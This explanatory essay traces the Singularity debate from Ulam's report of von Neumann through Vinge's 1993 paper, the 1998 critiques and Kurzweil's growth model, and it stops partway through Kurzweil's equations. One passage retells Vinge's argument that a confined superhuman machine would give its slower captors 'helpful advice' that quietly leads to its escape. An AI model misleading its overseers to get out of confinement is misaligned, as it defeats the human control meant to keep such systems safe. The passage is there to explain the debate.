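# The Singularity debate of the early 2000s: Vinge, Kurzweil and whether accelerating change implies a break

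## What was the argument about, and what do its terms mean?

The technological Singularity is a predicted transformation of human affairs by technology, usually one in which machines, or people altered by technology, become far more intelligent than any human alive today. The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s, but it became a subject of public debate in the 1990s and 2000s, largely through two American writers, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both started from the observation that technology was improving faster than it used to. The debate was over whether, if they were right and the acceleration continued, history must eventually break, so that what followed would obey different rules or be impossible to foresee. The alternative was that each decade would bring more change than the last, but no point would differ in kind from those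 around it.

### Where the word came from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the word "singularity" into print in this sense. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir for the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) described a conversation with his friend, a pioneer of the modern computer who had died in 1957. It had centred on the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

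Ulam's account is thin support for the claims later writers based on it. He does not date the conversation, put the words in quotation marks or make clear which of the two men said "singularity". He does not mention machine intelligence. Just before this passage, he quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its curiosity about science and that other things might come to occupy the human mind, so the conversation may have been as much about what people would care about as about what they would build. The exact phrasing also warrants some caution, because Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft hurriedly to meet a deadline and had not yet corrected it, though he still had time for changes.

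Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, presented Ulam's report of the remark as a quotation from von Neumann and left out both the opening about a conversation and the phrase about the human mode of life. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, credited von Neumann with the idea that progress is exponential, but Ulam had written only "accelerating", which fits several different curves. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was more careful. He called the passage Ulam's paraphrase and added that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman minds.

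Von Neumann's own published writing supports Vinge to a limited extent. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay for *Fortune* magazine excerpted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he held that even smaller technological changes than those in prospect had always transformed political and social relationships. He also wrote that an "accelerating industrial revolution" had reached an absolute limit in the first half of the twentieth century because it had run out of room. Until then, industry and states could spread over new territory, which gave them a safety margin. He expressly said that this limit did not apply to technological progress as such.

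The word "singularity" already had several technical meanings. Mathematicians call a point singular when a function stops being well behaved there. The function may go to infinity, as 1/*x* does when *x* approaches zero, or it may have a sharp corner, where its value is finite but it has no single slope. "Essential singularity" is a technical term in complex analysis for a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Nobody can now say whether von Neumann and Ulam meant the phrase in that exact sense. In physics, the standard example of a singularity is the centre of a black hole, where general relativity gives an infinite density. Around it lies an event horizon, a boundary that no signal from inside can cross to reach an outside observer.

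An older physical sense of "singularity" does not involve infinity. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points" at which a tiny cause has a large effect, and he argued that prediction becomes impossible at such points. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* collects his examples: a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight, and a word that starts a war.

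Vinge and Kurzweil drew on different meanings of "singularity". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he meant a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily" one where anything becomes infinite. He also took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Kurzweil's 2001 essay explains the mathematical term only through infinity, as the result of dividing a constant by a number that shrinks towards zero. Yet Kurzweil insisted that his own growth rates would stay finite.

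### Three senses of "the Singularity"

By the end of the 2000s the word had acquired so many uses that Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found that most of the discussion fell into three groups:

- The Singularity as superhuman intelligence is the arrival of minds that can improve on themselves and so leave human beings far behind, an idea most identified with the British statistician I. J. Good, whose own name for the runaway was an "intelligence explosion".
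- The Singularity as a prediction horizon is the point beyond which people of today cannot foresee or understand events, and this sense belongs above all to Vinge.
- The Singularity as a steep curve is the stretch of technological growth so rapid that it transforms human life, which is Kurzweil's sense.

The labels fit the people only roughly. Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", so for him the horizon exists only because of the new minds. Kurzweil also expected superhuman intelligence, but he denied that it would hide the future, because he thought humans can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life afterwards.

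Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on machine intelligence, argued that the three ideas support one another in their modest versions but conflict in their strong ones. The modest versions are that technology feeds on itself, that smarter minds would make a stranger world, and that such minds could build still smarter ones. The conflict appears when someone extends today's trend in computer chips to the year 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines. They are claiming to foresee a world that is unforeseeable under the strong version of the prediction horizon. They are also assuming that the machines would not change the pace of chip design, which contradicts the strong version of the intelligence explosion.

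### Four shapes of growth

Much of the dispute is about curves. Four recur, and they are easiest to tell apart by doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to become twice as large.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, like that of savings at a fixed rate of interest. The amount added each year keeps getting larger, which makes the growth look like acceleration, but the doubling time is the same on the steep part of the graph as on the flat part.

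In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time shrinks by a constant proportion over equal periods, for instance by half every ten years. Kurzweil claimed growth of roughly this kind for computers. He estimated that the computing speed a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Such a curve becomes enormous very quickly, but it is still finite at every date because the doubling time never reaches zero.

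Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a date that one can calculate. Its percentage rate rises with the size already reached. In the simplest case, when the quantity is twice as large, its percentage growth rate is also twice as high, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, the next two and a half, and the endless series of doublings fits into twenty years. The point at which the curve goes to infinity is called a finite-time singularity. Doubling times also shorten in double exponential growth, but they shorten as years pass rather than as the quantity grows.

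Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out much like exponential growth and then slows as it nears a ceiling. The doubling time lengthens, and once the quantity reaches half the ceiling, it never doubles again. Sandberg gives the example of scientific knowledge in a universe with a limited stock of useful facts, where each discovery makes the remaining ones harder to find. A few writers used "the Singularity" for the midpoint of such a curve, where change is fastest before it begins to slow.

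The table uses invented numbers to show how far the four curves diverge, and how late. Each starts at 1. The exponential curve doubles every ten years. The double exponential curve starts with a doubling time of ten years, which then halves every decade. The hyperbolic curve takes ten years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10 and would double every ten years without it.

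| Years elapsed | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 6.2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 15 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | infinite | 3.1 |
| 30 | 8 | about 1,100 | no value | 4.7 |

For more than eighteen years the double exponential quantity is larger than the hyperbolic one, which overtakes it only in the last year and a half before becoming infinite. An observer in year 15 could not tell from speed alone which of the two was heading for a finite-time singularity. The exponential and logistic quantities are also close together after ten years, although the logistic one will level off while the exponential one keeps growing. This is why people could look at the same records of population, output or computing power and disagree about which curve they followed.

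### Fast, discontinuous and infinite change

The word "singularity" made it easy to treat three claims as one, though none of them guarantees the others: that change is fast, that it is discontinuous, and that a curve describing it goes to infinity.

Change is fast only in comparison with something else, and Kurzweil compared it with the speed of human thought. He called the Singularity a "rupture in the fabric of human history", but wrote in the same essay that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". The two statements are compatible if the rupture is in the experience of people who can no longer keep up. On that reading, people who had merged with their technology, as Kurzweil expected many to do, would notice no break.

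Discontinuous change is change after which the old rules no longer describe what happens. It need not involve acceleration. Sandberg gives an example, which he traces to Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level. For a long time people see little progress, because they are poor at telling one level of sub-human ability from another. Then machine intelligence passes through the fairly narrow range of human intelligence and keeps rising. Human affairs change abruptly, although the machines improved at a steady pace throughout.

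As Vinge used the term, the Singularity could be sudden or gradual. In a hard takeoff, the transition to superhuman intelligence might take less than a hundred hours and come without obvious warning. A soft takeoff would take years, and even its beginning and end would be open to dispute. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard one.

Infinite change occurs in equations, but almost nobody expected it in the real world. Sandberg lists infinite progress among his nine meanings of "singularity" but comments that few, if any, hold it to be plausible. The one possible exception he names is the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined a collapsing universe that ends in a state of infinite information. Critics who object that nothing real grows to infinity are therefore correct, but they are refuting a view that hardly anyone held. Sandberg complained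 that the word "singularity" invited this dismissal.

A model that contains an infinity can still be useful. Sandberg observes that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity contain infinities, and physicists take these as marking where the theory stops applying. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who in 2001 fitted curves with a finite-time singularity to population and economic data, similarly read the infinite point as the sign of an abrupt change of regime. If a hyperbolic curve really does fit the past, it gives some reason to expect that growth will stop following that curve before a certain date. It doesn't show what will come instead, which could be collapse, a levelling off or a new kind of growth. An exponential curve gives no such date, because it remains finite at every point in time.

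### The main texts, 1958 to 2008

- 1958: Ulam's memoir of von Neumann reports the remark about an "essential singularity".
- 1960: Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fit a hyperbolic curve to world population and calculate that it reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.
- 1965: Good publishes *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, with the argument for an intelligence explosion.
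- 1983: Vinge writes an opinion piece for the January issue of *Omni* magazine. Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".
- 1993: Vinge presents *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In the same year the economist Michael Kremer publishes a model in which larger populations invent more and better technology feeds larger populations.
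- 1999: Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* introduces his law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, technology included, progress exponentially or faster.
- 2001: Kurzweil expands the law into an essay, and Johansen and Sornette publish their study of population and economic data.
- 2002: Theodore Modis fits a logistic curve to a list of turning points in the history of the universe and places the present about halfway along it.
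- 2005: Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, and Vinge gives his talk on hard and soft takeoffs.
- 2007: Yudkowsky separates the three schools of thought.
- 2008: The economist Robin Hanson publishes *Economics of the Singularity*, which describes economic history as a series of growth modes, long periods that each have one roughly constant exponential rate.

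## What did Vinge claim, and how did his first critics answer?

Vinge published an early version of the argument in *Omni* in 1983, but people mainly argued over his 1993 paper. Its abstract predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The evidence for these predictions is slight, consisting of one trend in computer hardware and one analogy with evolution. Much of the rest is openly speculative, and Vinge raised several of the best objections himself.

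### The argument of 1993

Vinge described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

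Vinge was more confident because he saw several routes, and only one of them has to work. But the first three all need better computer hardware, and in *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint with notes he added in 2003, he conceded that the fourth does too, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four would be set back.

Vinge considered it "very likely" that people would reach superhuman intelligence more easily by extending their own than by building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain. He called this approach intelligence amplification. His suggestions for it included letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and he thought the internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else did.

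Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. So Vinge also gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

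A hardware trend can be used to predict a date only if one also knows how much computing a brain does, and in 1993 nobody did. Vinge reported the opinions at a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge's window nearly coincides with the majority's range for hardware alone. But he also expected many false starts in developing the software, so that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had well surpassed the brain's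 power. He did not estimate how long that would take, and unless hardware reached parity early, his window leaves little time for it.

Vinge then argued that superhuman minds would cause a break in history because of their speed. Animals adapt to most problems no faster than natural selection allows, because a change is tested only by whether the animals that have it survive. Humans can test a change in their heads by imagining what would happen, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would, he argued, leave humans as far behind as humans have left the animals. They would also work on designing still more intelligent machines, the process Good called an intelligence explosion.

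This analogy draws on a single past case, in which more than speed changed. When humans began to plan ahead, they tested ideas faster, but the testing also became a different activity, one that used language and could be taught. Running the same kind of simulation on a faster machine changes only the speed.

Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the Singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a strong economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

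### Fast minds and different minds

Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed controlling such machines by confining them and using their results only after inspection. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to an escape. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the captors.

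Vinge called a human mind running at a higher speed weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would also be better in quality, though he admitted he could not say precisely how. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, and that parts of one mind could be copied and merged with another, until it was no longer clear what counted as a single self.

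The distinction exposes a gap in his case. His simulation argument supports weak superhumanity, because it concerns minds that do what humans do, only faster. His claim that the future would become impossible to understand needs the strong kind, and for that he offered little more than the expectation that fast minds would work on improving themselves. Vinge (1998) came close to acknowledging this in *Singularity*, a message to an email list. He wrote that if people copied human brains into computers and only ran them faster, the copies would not become much greater within themselves, although outsiders would still see a form of superhumanity.

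### How it might not happen

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that computers cannot have minds as humans do. If they were right, or if neurons were as powerful as the second minority at the workshop thought, hardware curves would begin to flatten in the early 2000s. Each generation of hardware is more complicated to design than the last, and nobody would be able to automate the design work. People would own extremely powerful computers, but none would ever develop a mind. This would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969. Stent had said that the development of transhuman intelligence would upset his forecast.

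By 2003 Vinge believed that this 1993 passage had missed the best argument against him, which concerned software. Engineers might have all the computing power they needed and still not know how to organise it. He expressed this in a half-joking rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Under Vinge's rule, the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware power then adds the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in software. When he first proposed the rule in 1998, he said he was not claiming it was true, and he admitted he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. But it does show that Moore's law could continue without leading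 to a Singularity.

In 1998, Vinge suggested how people might tell whether the Singularity was coming. If programmers went on specifying large systems step by step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to biological methods and accepted some unpredictability in return, and if ten or fifteen years later the most powerful systems were best described in terms used for animals, the Singularity was probably on its way.

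### The symposium of 1998

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. In September 1998, a two-week discussion followed on the email list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for improving human beings through technology. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later reprinted eight of the comments under the same title.

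The thirteen who commented were friendly critics. Good, Stent, the artificial-intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long were also invited but did not comment. As a result, Vinge noticed, hardly anyone in the symposium doubted that a machine could ever equal a human mind, though most people he talked to did. The objection he met most often there was to his claim that nobody could know what came afterwards.

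The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three separate claims in the word "Singularity": that technological progress would become extremely fast (verticality), that minds greater than human ones would exist (superintelligence), and that nobody could foresee what followed (unpredictability). Bostrom called it a purely verbal question whether the first two without the third would count as a Singularity, but he wanted it settled so that people would stop talking past one another. Vinge answered that verticality was just a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

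Long before his 2009 survey, Sandberg listed three varieties of Singularity, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick passed on in his comment. One was the prediction horizon, which Vinge confirmed was part of what he had meant. Another was the midpoint of an S-curve, and the third was the Transcension, in which people change into something completely unknowable. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous idea because it ended discussion, just as believers end it by appealing to the will of God.

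Several critics disliked the word "singularity" because it suggested infinity. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, remarked that any singularity disappears if one adds "a simple resistive term", much as friction keeps a motion from running away. In human affairs, he expected resistance to come from breakdowns, supply failures and the anger of those left behind, and he thought most of humanity would take no part in the Singularity. Vinge had never meant that anything would become infinite, and he told another commentator, Peter McCluskey, that this false suggestion was probably the word's greatest weakness. But he did not accept that the new minds would keep depending on everyone else, because he thought they would soon have their own infrastructure. Benford's friction would prevent infinite growth, but it would keep growth slow only if it were large enough, and he did not estimate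 its size.

Some of the discussion was about motives. The novelist David Brin placed the Singularity in a long line of transcendental hopes that had attracted clever people, though he also hoped it would happen, since he feared the alternative was self-destruction. Vinge replied that he himself had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need. The young Eliezer Yudkowsky held that the Singularity was both good and unavoidable. Vinge found this comment the most appealing and was most careful with it, noting that many successful ideologies had paired those two claims, whether or not they were true.

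### Could anyone know what lies beyond it?

Vinge's own statements had exposed him to criticism over unknowability. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said he used the word "singularity" because things would be "completely unknowable" past that point. Elsewhere he compared the gap between humans and their successors to the gap between goldfish and humans.

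Hanson thought the goldfish was the wrong comparison. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they have no capacity for abstract thought, and that theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems with this general capacity and systems without it. Humans already have it. They might need long explanations to understand a superior mind, but he saw little reason to think that such explanations would be impossible. Groups of people also already manage systems too complex for any one of them to understand. Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke admirers who used "unknowable" to silence anyone trying to think about the subject.

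Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a similar point about hardware. He argued that two computers with very different amounts of memory are still both computers, and that the difference that matters is between a computer and a wristwatch. But he allowed that some ideas might be too large for a human memory to hold. That exception supports much of Vinge's argument, because an idea that no human can hold in mind is incomprehensible in practice, even if the theory of computation allows humans to understand it in principle.

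The programmer Hal Finney made a more modest argument on the mailing list when he examined the common comparison with insects (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Insects probably have no understanding in the human sense, so their failure to understand people tells us little. But they do have a built-in model of the world, and it often predicts human behaviour well enough for their purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, some of which would catch them, and cockroaches and lice have done well living near people. By the same reasoning, humans might predict a few simple things about far greater minds without following their thoughts.

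Bostrom thought some things beyond the Singularity were predictable, and that this mattered in practice. If nothing beyond it could be known, nobody would have any reason to try to steer it, because no action now would have foreseeable effects then. A superintelligence would probably spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and if several were competing, economics would explain part of their behaviour. Most importantly, people would choose the values of the first superintelligences, so anyone who knew those values could predict the general direction of the world, which would move towards a fixed goal. A superintelligence could in principle be devoted to turning the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. This kind of prediction assumes that the builders give the machine the values they intend, and he acknowledged that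 a serious mistake could prevent this. He also granted that people might know the goal and still be unable to work out what a world arranged to serve it would look like.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that Vinge needed three hypotheses to be true together:

- The Dominant AI Hypothesis is that machines will, within a few decades, take over every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
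- The Incomprehensibility Hypothesis is that nobody can make predictions beyond that point.
- The Defeatist Hypothesis is that new technology will achieve anything the laws of physics allow, so that prediction is pointless.

Nielsen found the first highly questionable. People have not displaced bacteria, since the two mostly do not compete, and superintelligent machines might likewise occupy a niche that humans do not use. He answered the second by noting that a prediction need not be certain. Nobody knew for sure who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence beforehand strongly favoured Bill Clinton. He answered the third by noting that people keep discovering limits that would apply to any mind. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. He conceded that such limits are less interesting than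 the future of politics and society, and he was unsure that anyone could say much about that future.

Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that even a superintelligence could not reach. He told Hanson that he had only an intuition, not a decisive argument, against Hanson's view, and that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. In one version, an enormous society of simpler processes would feed its results to a decision-making part not much deeper than a human being. From outside, the whole might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he defended the weaker one that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. In *Singularity*, a post to the list about timing, Hanson (1998) found this claim hard to object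 to.

Vinge defended the word "Singularity" when Michael Lorrey argued on the list that the Singularity was only a horizon, which retreats as people improve themselves. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might well see it that way, but he doubted that they would still be the same person. He replied that one could describe a child as an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that the description tells us very little.

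### Would progress become so fast?

Hanson saw unknowability as a matter of degree and took timing to be the central issue. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants, given another billion years to improve their technology, might become superhuman and very hard to imagine. But Vinge expected superhuman machines within decades and a transformed world within a few years after that. Hanson considered this a radical claim that still lacked an argument.

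In his own comment, Hanson had argued that the idea of a runaway came from imagining an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter. If the task always stays equally hard, the engineer finishes each round sooner, and its intelligence reaches infinity within a finite time. But engineers usually make the easiest improvements first, and if each one is harder than the last, the difficulty can cancel out the gain in ability. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas first, so the return on further years of study falls. Average scores on intelligence tests rose through the twentieth century, but the rise did not speed up. Computers had made chip designers much more capable, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because the chips had become harder to design. Hanson added that a single jump in thinking speed should produce a single jump in output, not a permanently higher rate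 of growth.

In the post on timing, Hanson took Vinge's analogy with evolution to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and he checked this against history. Progress had accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, although human brains got no faster, and it hardly accelerated over the following century, when computer processors became vastly faster. Finney replied that computers had perhaps contributed too little so far to matter. If the world's total computing power kept growing, he argued, it would overtake the combined power of human brains within a few decades, and the effect might appear only then. Hanson was willing to suppose this, but he calculated that an economy driven by computers, and growing as fast as they then were, would double perhaps every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

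Finney's reply is fair, and it means the record up to 1998 could not settle the dispute. It also makes Vinge's position harder to test, because slow progress at any date can be blamed on computers still being too weak.

Yudkowsky made the most explicit argument for a runaway. He described, in an essay that Hanson quoted to the list, computers equal to humans taking over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of speed takes them two years of subjective time, which is less calendar time as they get faster, so the growth is hyperbolic and the speed becomes infinite after four calendar years. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in hardware doubling times. He also thought no one would expect twice as many chip researchers to halve the doubling time, though he had no figures for how their numbers had grown. Yudkowsky replied that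 the story only illustrated positive feedback and did not describe "a plausible situation". He still held that the human record is no guide once technology improves the minds that make technology, partly because he believed that with a computer as powerful as a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a superhuman scientific intelligence within five years.

Sullivan pointed out that the feedback loop already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, and the result so far had been exponential growth. He saw no reason for growth to become explosive. This is the best evidence anyone on the list offered on this point, but people still came up with the ideas in that loop, and people had not become any faster.

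Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, was sure that machines would one day reach human-level intelligence but doubted that they would quickly surpass it. The world already had plenty of human-level intelligence, he argued, and cognitive scientists had not used it to make themselves more intelligent. He doubted even more that a superintelligence would transform the world in days, because it would have to run experiments and wait for results, raise money, and work with organisations that move at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before any gain in productivity became visible. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", a rapid acceleration with no discontinuity, even if superintelligence appeared suddenly.

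On speed, Vinge referred More to his comments for Bostrom, which repeated the analogy with evolution. Hanson was right to call this inadequate, because More had described particular causes of delay and the analogy does not explain how a fast mind would get around them.

Alexander Chislenko, a computer scientist, thought that observers misled themselves by watching whatever quantity was growing fastest, which is often the one about to peak. They had watched population, then energy use, then expansion into space, forgetting each one when it slowed down and moving on to the next. Computer memory and speed were the latest. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge accepted the pattern but said there was an objective reason to watch computing power, because it has a plausible connection with superhuman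 intelligence. Chislenko replied that if people could already simulate the mind of a small insect, and in forty years had a million times the memory and speed, they would get "a lot of very fast insects" unless someone also found better methods of design.

### What was left of the concept

Ten days into the open discussion, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that its existence would lead to kinds of progress qualitatively less understandable than those of the past. He left open whether there would be a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, or no Singularity that anyone could recognise.

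He also said how he would bet, though he called betting foolish. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff arising from large numbers of small, connected computing devices. His second choice was no Singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. Two slower routes to a Singularity tied for third. One was intelligence amplification, and the other was the writer Gregory Stock's idea of people and machines gently merging into one global organism. He gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how much more likely he thought the first outcome was than the second.

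In another message headed *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) abandoned his assumption that Vinge had a specific concept supported by an analysis. It now seemed to him that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would follow were not part of the concept, and Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them.

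Hanson's criticism is a little harsh, since Vinge had given a reason for expecting speed and had said what would count as a sign that he was wrong. But Hanson had found the real difficulty, which is that the two statements Vinge was prepared to defend would be true even if a superintelligence took two centuries to change the world. Vinge's 1993 paper had been alarming because of its dates and the suddenness of the change it predicted, and he still relied on the hardware trend and the analogy with evolution for both.

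### From 1998 to the end of the window

Vinge spent much of the following decade examining cases in which he would be wrong. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, a speech to computer professionals, Vinge (2005) set out four scenarios, three of them based on different futures for Moore's law. In 2007 he gave another talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He argued that a Singularity would make long-range plans useless, but that if it never came, plans for more than fifty years ahead could matter greatly in practice. He called the condition common to his scenarios the Age of Failed Dreams. According to the foundation (2007), its main cause was software's continued failure to keep up with hardware, the possibility Vinge had ranked second in 1998.

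Vinge told the audience that the Singularity was still the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. That ranks it first among futures without a catastrophe, but leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. In the discussion afterwards, he answered "About four hours" when someone asked how long machines would be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it.

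In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the Singularity. The abridged texts in *The Singularity* (2008) include an introduction that repeats a standing joke about "the rapture of the geeks". Vinge's contribution, "Signs of the Singularity", described researchers whose experiment finally succeeds and transforms the world within hours. In the passages Gizmodo quoted, he gave two reasons to take this seriously: the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, and, again, the rise of humans among the animals. The worm is a poor precedent because it shows how quickly a finished program can copy itself between machines, whereas a hard takeoff also requires inventing new and better programs at that speed. In an interview from the same year, published by Orban in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he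 said most of his friends who talked about the subject thought a hard takeoff terribly unlikely. He found it less implausible than they did, and it frightened him.

As far as the record shows, Vinge, who died in March 2024, never changed his predicted dates for the Singularity. In his 2003 notes, he called the window from 2005 to 2030 reasonable. By 2010 friends were asking him whether the Singularity was on schedule, and Vinge (2010) told a conference on artificial intelligence that he still expected it in that window.

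The narrower of Vinge's two forecasts has failed. He expected people to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years of March 1993, and they did not. The wider forecast is still open in late 2026, with about four years left. In the 2010 talk he described the beings he had in mind as surpassing humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no existing system plainly meets that standard. One of the signs he proposed in 1998 appeared roughly when he said to look for it. From about 2012, researchers in artificial intelligence turned increasingly to neural networks. They train these networks on examples instead of programming them step by step, and often have to study their behaviour by experiment, as they would an animal's.

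## How did Kurzweil get from computing trends to a date?

Vinge based his dates on a hardware trend and other people's guesses about the brain. Kurzweil added a theory of why hardware keeps improving, a formula for how fast it improves, and his own estimate of how much computing a brain needs. He came to the subject as an inventor. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalled realising in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. He began to model how quickly processors, memory and other components were improving, so that he could design each product around the parts that would be available when it was ready.

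Kurzweil starts with the price of computing and the brain's computing power, then predicts human-level software by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, with his argument getting weaker at each step.

### A succession of S-curves

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. Moore's law covers only the last part of the chart because it concerns integrated circuits. The earlier machines were electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 American census, followed by machines built from relays, vacuum tubes and then separate transistors. Kurzweil called each technology a paradigm, which made Moore's law the fifth, and the line kept rising through every change.

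Each paradigm follows an S-curve, which levels off as engineers exhaust what the paradigm can do. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) explained that as a paradigm matures, investors fund the search for a replacement, which has usually found a small market of its own by then. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still hold the vacuum. By about 1960 transistors were already doing well in portable radios.

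A series of S-curves produces steady exponential growth only if each new method arrives on time and raises the ceiling by about the same factor. Four such transitions in one industry are weak evidence that the pattern will continue. Kurzweil replied that evolution, whether biological or technological, draws on resources that are "relatively unbounded", because each generation of tools helps to make the next and a changing environment keeps supplying new variations to try. He accepted in 2001 that matter and energy limit computing, but he thought nobody would get near that limit this century.

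Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but nanotube computers have not replaced silicon.

Kurzweil claimed that his law held for all technology, although most of his measurements came from information technology. One reader, in *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, suspected him of cherry-picking, since many technologies have not improved this way. The complaint would be more convincing with examples, but it is fair to ask for the failures as well as the successes before calling something a law.

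### The equations

Kurzweil's model follows a few quantities through time, *t*. *V* is the power of computing, measured as the calculations per second that a fixed sum buys. *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. The letters *c*₁ to *c*₄ stand for constants. He published a version in 2001 and a cleaner one in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book. The simplest form has two assumptions:

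V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

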